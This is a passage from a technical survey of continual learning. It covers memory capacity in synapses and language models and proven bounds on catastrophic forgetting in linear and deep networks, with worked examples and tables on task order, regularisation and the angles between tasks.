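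Cheng claims that hypernetworks escape the triangle. A hypernetwork outputs the weights of another network when given a context signal, such as a task label. On the ten digits split into five pairs, a hypernetwork reached 98.8% accuracy without forgetting, while plain gradient descent reached 18.7%. Cheng attributes this to the hypernetwork computing fresh weights for each task instead of carrying them forward.

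But the hypernetwork has its own weights, and Cheng trained these on all the tasks jointly, which gives up online learning. The counting argument also applies to these weights. A label that identifies one of K tasks carries only log₂ K bits, so the hypernetwork's weights must hold nearly all the task-specific information. Five tasks are too few to fill them. A richer context signal, such as a set of examples from the task, could supply more information, but if the learner has to store those examples, they count as part of its carried memory.

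According to Cheng's main theorem, forgetting is at least a fraction 1 − c/log₂ K of its maximum, where c is the number of bits that the context signal can convey to the weights. Without a context signal, c is zero, so every method should show maximum forgetting. Cheng's own results contradict this. Plain gradient descent forgot 97%, but three other methods with a measured c of zero forgot 55%, 12.5% (replay) and 6%.

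The proof treats weights that do not identify the current task as wrong for that task, which rules out solutions that work for several tasks. In the two-weight model, the setting (1, 1) solves both A and B but contains no information about which task is current. The proof also drops a term that would weaken the bound. Restoring it lowers the predicted minimum forgetting for five tasks to about 64%, and all three methods still forgot less.

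### How quickly two-state synapses forget

Theoretical neuroscientists have worked out how fast a fixed-size store loses old memories as it records new ones. They model synapses, the connections between neurons, whose strengths correspond to weights. The same mathematics applies to any store of N switches, each with only a few possible settings, that has to record each memory as it arrives.

Network models from the 1980s suggested that the number of memories a network can store grows in proportion to its number of synapses. Around 1990, Daniel Amit led a project to build such a network in an electronic chip. In *Memory capacity of neural network models*, Fusi (2021) recounts that new memories overwrote old ones so fast that the network could store practically nothing. The earlier models had allowed synaptic strengths to grow without limit, which is impossible in a physical device.

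The simplest bounded synapse has two states, +1 and −1. The signal of a memory then decays as follows:

1. Each memory is a random pattern that requests +1 or −1 at each of the N synapses. A synapse adopts the requested state with probability q and otherwise stays as it was.
2. To measure how well the synapses match one particular memory, count +1 for every match and −1 for every mismatch, and take the average. Right after storage this average is q, because a fraction q of the synapses have adopted the requested state and the others match it only by chance.
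3. Each later memory leaves a given synapse alone with probability 1 − q. After t later memories, the average match is q(1 − q)ᵗ.
4. Synapses that have nothing to do with the memory also produce an average match, which is typically about 1/√N in size. Dividing the signal by this noise gives the strength of the memory:

strength = √N × q(1 − q)ᵗ ≈ √N × q × e^(−qt).

If a memory counts as lost when its strength falls below 1, it lasts for about ln(q√N)/q later memories. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) gives the same formula divided by the rate at which new memories arrive, which expresses the lifetime in units of time.

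The table applies the formula to a million synapses and to ten billion. The last row uses q = e/√N, which gives the longest lifetime.

| Switching probability q | Initial strength, N = 10⁶ | Lifetime, N = 10⁶ | Lifetime, N = 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 9 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 44 | 87 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 229 | 687 |
| e/√N | 2.7 | 367 | 36,788 |

For any fixed q, the lifetime grows only logarithmically with N. At q = 0.5, having ten thousand times as many synapses less than doubles it. If q shrinks as the network grows, the lifetime can reach √N/e, but every memory then starts out barely detectable. Fusi notes that stronger memories can be retrieved from more distorted cues, so a memory just above the threshold can be retrieved only from a nearly perfect cue.

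These lifetimes are optimistic in that they assume an ideal observer who can read every synapse directly. They also assume that the memories are random and unrelated, and that the network sees each one only once.

A million two-state synapses can hold a million bits, so the counting argument alone does not explain a lifetime of nine memories. According to Benna and Fusi's *Efficient Online Learning with Low Precision Synaptic Variables*, two-state synapses can hold a number of memories proportional to N if the learner uses precise weights during learning and rounds them to two states only at the end. This requires temporary storage for the precise weights. Most of the loss therefore comes from having to record each memory immediately in two-state synapses.

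Amit and Fusi (1994) found in *Learning in Neural Networks with Material Synapses* that a network can avoid the logarithmic limit only if some property of the learning process changes with the network's size. One option is to make q smaller as the network grows. Another is sparse coding, in which each memory activates only a small fraction of the neurons, so it disturbs fewer synapses but also contains less information.

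### Synapses with more states

Giving each synapse more levels of strength extends the memory lifetime by a limited amount. Fusi reports from 2007 work with Larry Abbott that m levels multiply the lifetime by at most about m², and that the lifetime still grows only logarithmically with the number of synapses, N. Biological synapses appear to have at most 26 distinguishable strengths, so the gain could be at most a factor of about 700.

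A synapse can also have hidden states that do not affect its current strength but do affect how easily it changes. Lahiri and Ganguli, in *A memory frontier for complex synapses*, derived a limit for every possible synapse with M internal states and two visible strengths. With one new memory per unit of time, they proved that

- the initial strength of a memory is at most √N, and
- its strengths at all later times add up to at most √N(M − 1).

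The strength of a memory in such a synapse is a sum of exponentially decaying terms. Given the second limit, the best way to be strong at some late time t is to have a single term with a decay time of exactly t. This gives a strength of √N(M − 1)/(et), which falls to 1 at

t = √N(M − 1)/e.

No synapse of this kind can preserve a memory for longer. With two internal states (M = 2), the limit is √N/e, which slow two-state synapses already reach. With 20 internal states and a million synapses (N = 10⁶), the limit is about 7,000 memories, but a synapse that reached it would again give new memories an initial strength of only 2.7. The best designs for retaining memories at late times are chains of states whose ends are hard to leave, which protects old memories but makes new ones difficult to store.

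Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, designed a synapse that stores new memories strongly and keeps them for a long time. They compare it to a row of beakers connected by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the synapse's visible strength, and storing a memory adds or removes liquid there. Each successive beaker is twice as wide, and each successive tube is half as wide. Old changes gradually flow into the large beakers, where new ones hardly disturb them, and later flow back and affect the visible strength again.

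In this design, the strength of a memory falls roughly as 1/√t. A slower power-law decay would not work, because the accumulated effects of old memories would make the synapse's strength fluctuate more and more widely. With 1/√t decay, the squared contributions of past memories add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows only logarithmically, so a modest range of synaptic strengths is enough.

*Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (Fusi, 2017) compares how different designs scale with N. The cascade model in the table is an earlier design in which repeated changes in one direction make a synapse harder and harder to reverse. The last row is the beaker design.

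| Synapse | Initial strength | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, fast | √N | log N |
| Two states, slow | constant | √N |
| m levels with hard limits | √N/m | m² log N |
| Cascade | √N/log N | √N/log N |
| Bidirectional cascade | √(N/log N) | N/log N |

For a human brain with about 10¹⁴ synapses, Benna and Fusi estimate that their design could increase the number of memories by a factor of almost 10⁷. That figure leaves out the logarithm. Including it, by dividing N/ln N by √N, gives a factor of about 300,000, although the formulas omit constants that could raise or lower this. The design also performs much worse if increases and decreases in synaptic strength are not balanced.

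The beaker design is consistent with Lahiri and Ganguli's limit because each of its synapses has many more internal states. A million synapses need about ten beakers each to cover a million memories. With 35 levels per beaker, a synapse has about 51 bits of internal state instead of one, so part of the longer memory lifetime comes from extra storage. Benna and Fusi found that slower beakers need fewer levels, and that two can be enough for the slowest.

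### Bits per parameter

Artificial networks usually store each weight in 16 or more bits and can be trained on the same data many times. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models hold in practice by training them on random data. Random data contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the data set grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

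Other experiments found lower figures. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented facts, and the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. Storing the weights in 8 bits made no difference, but with 4 bits the figure fell to 0.7. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data approach with random labels and a different family of transformers (the type of network behind most language models), and found 0.78 bits per parameter. Capacity per parameter therefore depends on the network's design, the kind of data and the training.

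Suppose a model has to recall people's birth dates, each of which could be any day in a given century. There are about 36,500 possibilities, so each date takes about 15 bits. A model with a billion parameters could hold roughly 50 million dates at 0.78 bits per parameter, 130 million at 2 bits and 240 million at 3.6 bits. This assumes that the question includes the name and that the model stores nothing else.

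At 2 bits per parameter, a seven-billion-parameter model holds 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a larger public collection of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 runs through the data.

A stream of 1,000 unrelated 15-bit facts per second would still fill the seven-billion-parameter model in under 11 days. A continual learner may reach its limit sooner, because it might see each fact only once, while the 2-bit figure requires 1,000 exposures to each fact.

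### Size without interference

A model may also have to be very large to prevent training on one input from ever affecting its outputs on distant inputs, whatever those outputs are. This requirement has little to do with how much the model stores. For small gradient steps, preventing such interference requires the gradients of the output with respect to the weights to be orthogonal for any two distant inputs. A model with P weights can have at most P nonzero, mutually orthogonal gradients.

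If the input has n coordinates, and each can take ten well-separated values, there are 10ⁿ mutually distant inputs. A model that shares no weights between distant inputs therefore needs at least 10ⁿ weights, or 10²⁰ with only 20 coordinates, and is in effect a lookup table. A practical network has to share weights between distant inputs, so it can't avoid forgetting without some record of the old tasks.

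### When "capacity" means a loss

Chakraborty and Raghavan (2025), in *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning*, conclude that a network's capacity "diverges" if tasks keep changing, whatever its architecture or training method. They define capacity in terms of loss rather than bits, so a higher capacity means a worse model. At each point in the sequence, they find the lowest loss the model can achieve on all tasks so far. They then take the highest such value up to each point and add these values up over the remaining tasks.

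The theorems assume that every new task differs from the earlier ones by at least a fixed amount, and that the loss changes with these differences at no less than a fixed rate. Each task therefore adds at least a constant amount to the total, which grows without limit as tasks continue. If the differences between tasks kept shrinking, the total could stay finite.

The summed loss can diverge even if the model passes every task. For example, a learner with a steady loss of 0.01 would pass every test with a tolerance of 0.05, but its summed loss would grow without limit. One of the theorems also assumes that the gradient of the loss on earlier tasks never falls below a fixed positive size. At a parameter setting inside the permitted range that minimises every task's loss, this gradient is zero, so the theorem excludes sequences where the learner finds a common solution.

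Chakraborty and Raghavan also report experiments in which their measure grew as tasks changed. The networks all trained with replay and ranged from a small one that learned sine waves to a language model with 134 million parameters. The experiments support the claim that the problem occurs in practice more strongly than the theorems support the claim that it is unavoidable.

### What a bounded learner should give up

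A learner with limited memory has to choose what to keep. In *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025) solve this problem exactly for a simple kind of prediction. The learner tracks hidden quantities that drift randomly over time. At each step, it receives noisy measurements and has to estimate the current values with as little squared error as possible. It already knows how the quantities drift and how noisy the measurements are, so it only has to decide what to remember.

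The learner's memory may contain, on average, at most B bits of information about past measurements. An average limit is easier to analyse than a strict limit on storage, and it approximates the strict limit well at large scale.

With unlimited memory, the best method is the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that combines all past measurements into one estimate. With limited memory, the best learner stores a blurred version of this estimate. For a single quantity, its long-run error is

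M + 4^(−B) × λ.

M is the error that remains even with unlimited memory. λ is the variance of the Kalman estimate, which measures how much the history reveals about the current value. Each additional bit cuts the error caused by limited memory to a quarter. (The paper says that B is in bits but writes the factor as exp(−2B), which is correct only for nats, units of about 1.44 bits.)

To store several independent quantities, the learner should choose a common error level D and spend ½ log₂(λ/D) bits on each quantity whose λ is above D and none on the others. It lowers D until it has used the whole budget.

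Suppose we have two bits of memory to store three quantities, with variances of 16, 4 and 1. The table shows the best allocation of those bits, and how it changes if errors on the third quantity count 16 times as much. The errors exclude M, which no amount of memory can reduce.

| Variance λ | Bits | Error | Bits if the third counts 16 times | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
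| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

When the three quantities matter equally, the best learner's total error is 5, compared with about 8.3 if it divided its memory equally among them. It stores nothing about the third quantity, and would start to do so only with a budget above three bits. If the third quantity matters more, the learner can use some of its memory on it, but its errors on the other two then double.

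Quantities that change slowly should get more memory, because old measurements of them stay useful longer. Wen and colleagues give an example with 300 quantities in three equal groups, which keep 99%, 95% and 90% of their value from one step to the next, apart from random noise. By their formula, the slowest group should get all the memory up to a total of about 118 bits, and the fastest should get none until the total exceeds about 223 bits.

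The learner must also update its memory using only the old memory and the newest measurement. Wen and colleagues prove that this is possible without extra error when the quantities are independent. They also give conditions under which it is possible for related quantities. In one example, these conditions failed when memory was scarce, and the best allocation in that case is unknown.

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton suggest that this kind of scarcity is normal. Under their "big world hypothesis", the world in many problems is vastly larger than the learner, so the learner can never represent the best response to every situation. It has to use approximate solutions and keep adjusting them to the situations it currently faces. On this view, some forgetting is optimal, because the memory used for an old task could be more useful for another.

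However, whether forgetting is optimal depends on the objective. Wen and colleagues' learner minimises its error on the present values, so keeping information that no longer helps to predict them has no benefit. If the learner must still pass the tests of old tasks, the objective has to include that requirement, for example through the extra weight on the third quantity. In a large world, retaining old tasks uses capacity that the learner needs for other things, and the objective determines which tasks are worth retaining.

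### Tasks that share storage

The counting argument is much less restrictive when tasks have something in common. Storing the 10,000 products of two whole numbers between 0 and 99 as unrelated facts would take about 130,000 bits, but a short multiplication procedure gives all of them. Fusi similarly argues that the brain can save space by storing only the part of an experience that it could not have predicted from what it already knows.

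Language models appear to do something like this when they reach capacity. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise individual examples until their capacity is full, then memorise less of each example and begin to generalise as the amount of data grows further. In Wen and colleagues' example with related quantities, each linked pair received more than twice as much memory as a single independent quantity, because information about one member of the pair also helped predict the other.

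Sharing across tasks can keep a learner within its capacity indefinitely only if new tasks bring less and less new information. If every task adds at least R bits that the learner couldn't have derived from earlier tasks, a store of B bits can fully retain at most B/R tasks. If the first task instead adds 1,000 bits and each later task adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 2,000 bits.

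If a single setting of the model's parameters solves all the tasks, the model's size doesn't prevent it from retaining them. The obstacle is then the memory needed to find that setting, as in Chen and colleagues' kdb/ε bound.

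## How much does ordinary gradient descent forget, and does repetition help?

Plain gradient descent carries only its weights from one task to the next. After one pass over tasks A and B, it left the two-weight model at (1.5, 0.5), although (1, 1) solves both. If the two tasks keep repeating, the model approaches (1, 1).

| After training on | Weights | Squared error on A | Squared error on B | Squared distance from (1, 1) |
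|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | (1.25, 0.75) | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 |
| A | (1, 0.75) | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| B | (1.125, 0.875) | 0.0156 | 0 | 0.0313 |

In 2022, Evron and colleagues worked out how far this holds for linear regression in general. They assume that each task has fewer independent inputs than the model has weights, that training on each task runs to convergence, and that one setting of the weights fits every example of every task. Their results cover error on the training examples, not on new inputs from the same tasks.

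### Training as projection

Since gradient descent run to convergence ends at the nearest point of the task's solution set, training on a task is a projection. Let w* be the common solution closest to zero, and call w − w* the model's offset. The solutions of task t differ from w* only in directions that do not affect the outputs on the task's inputs. Training on the task therefore deletes the part of the offset that lies along those inputs and keeps the rest. If Pₜ stands for this deletion, then

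wₜ − w* = Pₜ(wₜ₋₁ − w*).

Starting from zero weights, the offset after k tasks is

wₖ − w* = −Pₖ ⋯ P₂P₁w*.

If the rows of a matrix Xₜ are the inputs of task t, the squared error on that task is now

‖XₜPₖ ⋯ P₂P₁w*‖².

The error on each task was zero right after training on it, so the average of this quantity over the k tasks is the model's forgetting.

The projection for task A sets the first component of the offset to zero. The projection for task B subtracts the average of the two components from each. The offset starts at (−1, −1), becomes (0, −1) after A and (0.5, −0.5) after B. The error on A's input after B equals the first component, 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25, as shown in the table.

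Deleting part of a vector cannot make it longer, so training never moves the weights further from w*. Performance on old tasks can still get worse. The first round of training on B halved the squared distance from (1, 1) but raised the error on A from 0 to 0.25.

All of this depends on the tasks sharing a solution. If training alternates between A and a task C that requires w1 = 0, then w1 switches between 1 and 0 forever. After each switch, the squared error on the other task is 1, although w1 = 0.5 would keep both errors at 0.25.

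### One pass in the worst order

Evron and colleagues scale the inputs and w* so that forgetting cannot exceed 1. They construct a sequence of k tasks, each seen once, for which forgetting comes within about 1/√k of that maximum.

The idea works with just two weights, where each task's solution set is a line through w*. Suppose the first 78 of 100 tasks have nearly the same line, and the model starts on it at a distance of 1 from w*. Each of the last 22 tasks turns the line by about 4 degrees, until it is at right angles to the first. Each turn removes about half a percent of the squared distance from w*, so after all 22 turns the squared distance is still 0.89. But the model's offset from w* is now at right angles to the line for the first 78 tasks, so the squared error on each of them is also 0.89. Averaged over all 100 tasks, forgetting is 0.79. With 10,000 tasks, of which the last 222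 turn the line, forgetting is 0.98.

More turning tasks would preserve more of the distance but leave fewer tasks that the model forgets almost completely. The best balance gives the 1/√k.

### Repeating the tasks in a cycle

Now suppose T tasks come back in a fixed cycle, and let k count the visits to tasks, so that ten passes over five tasks make k = 50. For three or more tasks and more than T passes, Evron and colleagues prove that worst-case forgetting is at least

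T²/(24ek)

and at most the smaller of

T²/√k and T²(d − r_max)/(2k).

Here d is the number of weights and r_max is the largest rank of any task, where a task's rank is its number of independent inputs. Forgetting therefore goes to zero for every collection of tasks that share a solution, but this can take a long time. With ten tasks, T²/√k drops below 1 only after 10,000 visits, or 1,000 passes through all ten.

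In 2023, Mark Kong and colleagues proved an upper bound of T³/k, up to a constant. It is tighter than the older bound of T²/√k whenever there are more than T passes, which is the whole range the older bound covers. After 1,000 passes over ten tasks, the new bound is about 0.1, while the lower bound is 0.00015. Ignoring constants, the upper bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of T.

### Why forgetting can vanish while the weights are far from w*

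A projection moves the weights at a right angle to the solution set, so by Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from w* falls by exactly the squared length of the step. In the table, the first step from A to B has a squared length of 0.5, and the squared distance falls from 1 to 0.5. The squared lengths of all the steps can't add up to more than the initial squared distance, so the steps eventually become short.

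When tasks repeat in a cycle, the weights reach every task's solution set once per pass. If they hardly move during a pass, they stay close to all of these sets, so the error on every task is small. The steps were also short in the one-pass construction, but the old tasks never returned, so many short steps could carry the weights far from the old solution sets.

A model can be close to every solution set and still be far from w*. For example, two lines that cross at a very small angle stay near each other a long way from the crossing. If the angle is 1 degree, the model's squared distance from w* can still be 97% of its initial value after 100 visits, even though its forgetting is below 0.00015. A smaller angle makes the approach to w* even slower, so no bound on the distance can hold for all pairs of tasks. But forgetting on two tasks is at most about 1/(2ek) after k visits, whatever the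 angle, which is 0.0018 after 100 visits.

### Tasks in random order

If the task at each step is drawn at random, expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r)/k, where r is the average rank of the tasks. Unlike the bounds for cycles, this doesn't grow with T. Evron and colleagues also compared random and cyclic orders for a two-weight model on 128 tasks chosen to be hard for a cycle, and the random order led to less forgetting.

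Random order helps because the next task is a fair sample of all the tasks, so the expected error on it before training equals the average error over all tasks. With the scaling above, the error on the next task before training is at most the squared length of the next step, and the squared step lengths add up to at most 1. The expected error averaged over k visits is therefore at most 1/k.

This argument does not show how good the final weights are, because the expected error can rise from one visit to the next. Suppose nine tasks are copies of A and the tenth is B. At (1, 0), the average error over the ten tasks is 0.1. After one more random task, the expected average is 0.1125, because the model has a one in ten chance of training on B, which would make it worse on all nine copies of A. A learner that also kept a running average of its past weights could use that average as its final model,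 with a guarantee of order 1/k. The 2025 papers are mostly about learners that use only the latest weights.

For those learners, the 2022 bound is weak when the model is large. If the model has a million more weights than the average rank, the bound gives no information until k exceeds nine million. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) removed the dependence on d with a bound of order 1/k^(1/4). It showed that training on a whole task to convergence is equivalent to a single step of stochastic gradient descent on a different loss, half the squared distance from the weights to the task's solution set. The gradient of this loss points away from the nearest solution and is as long as the distance to it, so a step of size 1 lands on that solution. Earlier theory about the last step of stochastic gradient descent required smaller steps. *Fast Last-Iterate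 Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues, 2025) then improved the bound to 1/√k.

Both bounds also hold when every task appears exactly once, in random order. Repetition is therefore not necessary, and shuffling a long enough adversarial sequence would remove most of the forgetting.

Other orders do need repetition. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an order that always picks the task least similar to the last one. In the experiments, which included a linear classifier for images, this order reduced the average error faster than a random order. But they proved that the order can fail catastrophically if each task appears only once. If tasks may repeat, the error falls at least as fast as 1/k^(1/3).

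### Slowing down as tasks accumulate

A learner can do better by not training on each task to convergence. In *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025) present tasks in random order and add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared change in the weights. A fixed λ, chosen for the planned number of visits k, gives a bound of order (log k)/k, while a λ that grows from visit to visit gives one of order 1/k. With constants included, the growing penalty has the better guarantee from about 55 visits. Taking fewer and fewer gradient steps as the visits go on works equally well.

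The table compares the bounds on the average error over all tasks, without constants.

| Method | Bound | At k = 10,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (d − r)/k | 0.1 if d − r = 1,000 | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
| No penalty | 1/k^(1/4) | 0.1 | Evron and colleagues, 2025 |
| No penalty | 1/√k | 0.01 | Attia and colleagues |
| Fixed penalty | (log k)/k | 0.0009 | Levinstein and colleagues |
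| Growing penalty | 1/k | 0.0001 | Levinstein and colleagues |

No method can guarantee better than order 1/k on this measure, because some tasks may not have come up yet. If one of k tasks differs from all the others, k random draws miss it with probability about 37%, and the learner then can't know what that task requires. The growing penalty achieves the 1/k rate, so the upper and lower bounds match. Attia and colleagues left open whether plain gradient descent without a penalty can also reach 1/k.

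A learner with more memory can do much better on tasks the model has already seen. With the full d × d record described earlier, it has no error on them. Levinstein and colleagues prove that a penalty that treats all weights equally cannot get the error below order 1/k, even on these tasks.

The growing penalty also reduces plasticity. In a sequence of 100 visits, the proposed schedule lets training remove at most 19% of the model's error on the first task and at most 0.5% on the hundredth. The average error over all tasks becomes small, but the model does not master each task when it arrives. If a late task requires something new, the model will probably fail that task's test.

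### Deep networks where repetition fails

In linear models, repeating tasks that share a solution always drives forgetting to zero eventually, because their solution sets are flat. The solution sets of deep networks are usually curved and may consist of separate pieces. In *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026) studied networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. They proved that training with a vanishingly small penalty on weight changes still amounts to projecting onto the nearest solution, apart from the overall scale of the weights. But repeated projection onto curved sets can fail to reach a shared solution, even when one exists.

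Their counterexample has four weights and two tasks. The model's output on the input (x1, x2) is

(u1² − v1²)x1 + (u2² − v2²)x2,

and its sign is the predicted label. Each task has one example with a positive label. The inputs are approximately (1/9, 1) and (1/9, −1), and a task counts as solved when the output is at least 1. Setting u1 = 4 and the other weights to zero solves both tasks.

Starting from zero, the model never finds this solution. The nearest way to solve the first task is to set u2 to about 1, because using u1 alone would require a value of about 3. The second task needs the opposite sign on x2, so training on it lowers u2 and raises v2, and returning to the first task reverses this. u1 stays at exactly zero because the output depends on its square, so a tiny change from zero has almost no effect. Each time the model trains on one task, it ends up outputting about 1 on that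 task and about −1, the wrong label, on the other. This continues forever, whatever order the tasks come in.

The difference u² − v² can be any number, so this model can represent the same functions as a linear model with two weights, for which repetition would succeed. The failure therefore comes from how the weights produce the function. It also doesn't depend on starting exactly at zero, because Schliserman and colleagues can adjust the inputs to cause a similar failure for starting points anywhere within a given distance of zero.

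They also prove a positive result for networks with smooth activation functions. If the weights start close enough to a solution common to all the tasks, repeating the tasks in cyclic or random order brings the weights to such a solution exponentially fast. The region in which this is guaranteed shrinks roughly with the square of the number of tasks, and the guaranteed speed tends to fall as networks get deeper. Schliserman and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models may start in such a region, because these models often do fairly well on new tasks before any further training. They do not show that any particular model does.

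### Wide networks and short training

In *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026) found conditions under which plain gradient descent without replay forgets very little in a single pass. Their network has one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. Each task has four clusters of points, two for each label, arranged so that no straight boundary separates the labels. The cluster centres of different tasks are orthogonal.

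For K tasks with d-dimensional inputs, forgetting goes to zero as d grows, both on the training examples and on new inputs. This holds with about d²K examples per task, about d² training steps and about d⁸K⁴ hidden units, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Even with d = 10 and K = 3, the width formula gives 8.1 billion hidden units. In the experiments, much smaller networks, with 100 to 10,000 hidden units, showed the same trends. Wider networks forgot less, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 units made little difference.

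More data on the later tasks also reduced forgetting of the first. Because the tasks are orthogonal, the real pattern in a later task barely affects the first one. Much of the damage comes from chance patterns in a small sample, which larger samples average out. More data also reduced forgetting on handwritten digits, where the first task had 50 examples and only the second task's sample grew. Longer training increased forgetting. When Taheri and colleagues trained a model on six tasks in sequence, doubling the steps per task from 2,000 to 4,000 made it fit the first task better initially but left it with a higher loss on that task by the end.

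The theorem depends on the weights staying so close to their starting values that the network behaves almost like a linear model. In this regime, Taheri and colleagues show that a fixed penalty on weight changes is equivalent to a smaller step size and does not improve their bounds. This is compatible with the benefit that Levinstein and colleagues found, because smaller steps help when tasks overlap and the unpenalised learner trains to convergence. In the setting Taheri and colleagues study, the tasks are orthogonal and training already stops early.

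### Bounds for any architecture

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general analysis. It assumes only limits on how steep the loss is (L) and how quickly its slope changes (β), and doesn't require a particular network or a single solution that works for every task.

Suppose the learner takes a step of size η against the new task's gradient. To a first approximation, the old task's loss falls by η times the inner product of the two tasks' gradients. Curvature can add at most βη²L²/2. Adding up all the steps gives a bound on the rise in the old task's training loss:

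rise ≤ −(total gradient alignment) + (βL²/2) × (sum of squared step sizes).

If the gradients mostly agree, training on the new task can improve performance on the old one. If they conflict, the first term is positive and the bound allows a large loss on the old task.

The second term, the curvature term, depends heavily on the step sizes. In an example with ten tasks of 1,000 steps each, the initial step size is c and the first task is the one to retain. In units of βc²L²/2, the curvature term is 9,000 if the step size is constant, about 18 if it decays within each task and restarts at the next, and 0.0009 if it keeps decaying across all the tasks.

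Performance on new inputs from an old task also depends on how strongly the final model reflects its particular training examples. Zheng and colleagues bound how much later training can magnify the effect of changing one old example. Their bound grows exponentially with the number of later tasks when using restarts, but only as a power of the number of tasks when using continuous decay.

These are upper bounds, so a large value does not mean that a network will forget. The alignment term also depends on the path training takes, which nobody knows beforehand. In tests on 100 image classes split into ten tasks, measured alignment tracked the change in training loss most closely under continuous decay.

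Continuous decay protects old tasks partly by limiting what the model can learn later. In the example with ten tasks, the step sizes on the tenth task add up to about 0.1c, compared with about 7.5c if the schedule restarts. With steps that small, the model could not learn a new task that requires a large change in the weights.

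## When does similarity between tasks cause forgetting?

Some studies attribute forgetting to tasks that are too similar, others to tasks that are too different, and others to tasks in between. They disagree partly because "similar" has several meanings. The easiest meaning to analyse is the angle between two tasks' inputs in a linear model. Evron and colleagues found exactly how forgetting depends on this angle.

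### Two linear tasks at an angle

The first principal angle between two tasks is the smallest angle between any linear combination of one task's inputs and any linear combination of the other's. Each later angle is the smallest that remains when the new directions must be perpendicular to those already chosen from the same task, until one task has no directions left. Tasks A and B of the two-weight model have one input each, (1, 0) and (1, 1), so their only principal angle is 45 degrees.

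Evron and colleagues prove that learning the second of two tasks causes no forgetting of the first, whatever the targets, if and only if every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees. They again assume that the tasks share a solution and that training runs to convergence. At 90 degrees, changing the model's outputs on the new inputs does not change its outputs on the old ones. At 0 degrees, the tasks share a direction along which the model already gives the right output, so training changes nothing there.

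The theorem assumes that the tasks have a common solution. Tasks A and C are at 0 degrees but have no common solution, so learning C makes the model forget A. At other angles, forgetting also depends on the targets. Task F's input, (1, −1), is at 45 degrees to A's, but the model's weights after A already solve F, so training on F causes no forgetting, though it would if F had a different target.

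If training alternates between the two tasks, forgetting after k steps is at most

½ × the largest value of (cos²θ)^(k−1) × (1 − cos²θ),

where θ runs over the nonzero principal angles. This is the average error on the two tasks, scaled as before so that it cannot exceed 1.

The two-weight model shows where the formula comes from. After training on A, the model is on A's solution line, a distance of 1 from the common solution. Training on B moves it to the nearest point on B's line, which reduces the distance to cos θ. That point is cos θ × sin θ away from A's line, so the squared error on A is cos²θ × sin²θ. Each later step multiplies the squared distance by another cos²θ. The formula includes ½ because the model has no error on the task it has just learned. For A and B, the formula gives 0.125 after one pass and 0.031 after two, half the errors on A in the earlier table.

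| Angle | After 1 pass (k = 2) | After 5 passes (k = 10) | After 50 passes (k = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| 10° | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.0007 |
| 18° | 0.043 | 0.019 | below 0.00001 |
| 45° | 0.125 | 0.0005 | below 0.00001 |
| 80° | 0.015 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |

After one pass through two tasks, forgetting is greatest when their solution lines meet at 45 degrees. At smaller angles, the model forgets less because a point on one line is close to the other. At larger angles, it forgets less because moving to the second line takes it most of the way to the common solution. Repeating the tasks therefore quickly removes the forgetting at large angles but makes little difference at very small ones. The worst angle satisfies sin²θ = 1/k, where k is the number of training steps, counting two per pass, so it falls to 18 degrees after five passes and 6 degrees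 after fifty. This may be why Tsipory and colleagues' order, which always picks the least similar task next, beat a random one.

### Overlap multiplied by what is left to learn

In an earlier analysis, *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020) concluded that forgetting gets worse the more closely two tasks align. They studied networks so wide that their features hardly change during training, which makes them behave like linear models. They derived an exact expression for how much the outputs on an old task change. This change depends mainly on the overlap between the tasks' features, given by the cosines of the principal angles, and on the residual, which is the model's error on the new task before training on it.

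They then simplified this expression to an upper bound, the square of the largest cosine times the squared size of the whole residual. Small angles have large cosines, so they concluded that aligned tasks carry a high risk of forgetting.

Evron and colleagues replied that the bound is loose, and illustrated this with two tasks. The first has one example, with input (1, 0, 0, 0). The second has the same example and another with input (0, 1, 0, 0). Learning the second task cannot cause forgetting, because it includes the first, yet the bound allows an average error of 0.25. The bound combines the overlap in the first direction, where nothing is left to learn, with the residual in the second direction, where there is no overlap.

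But looseness is only part of the explanation. If each task has a single input of length 1, the product is exact:

error on the old task = cos²θ × error on the new task just before training on it.

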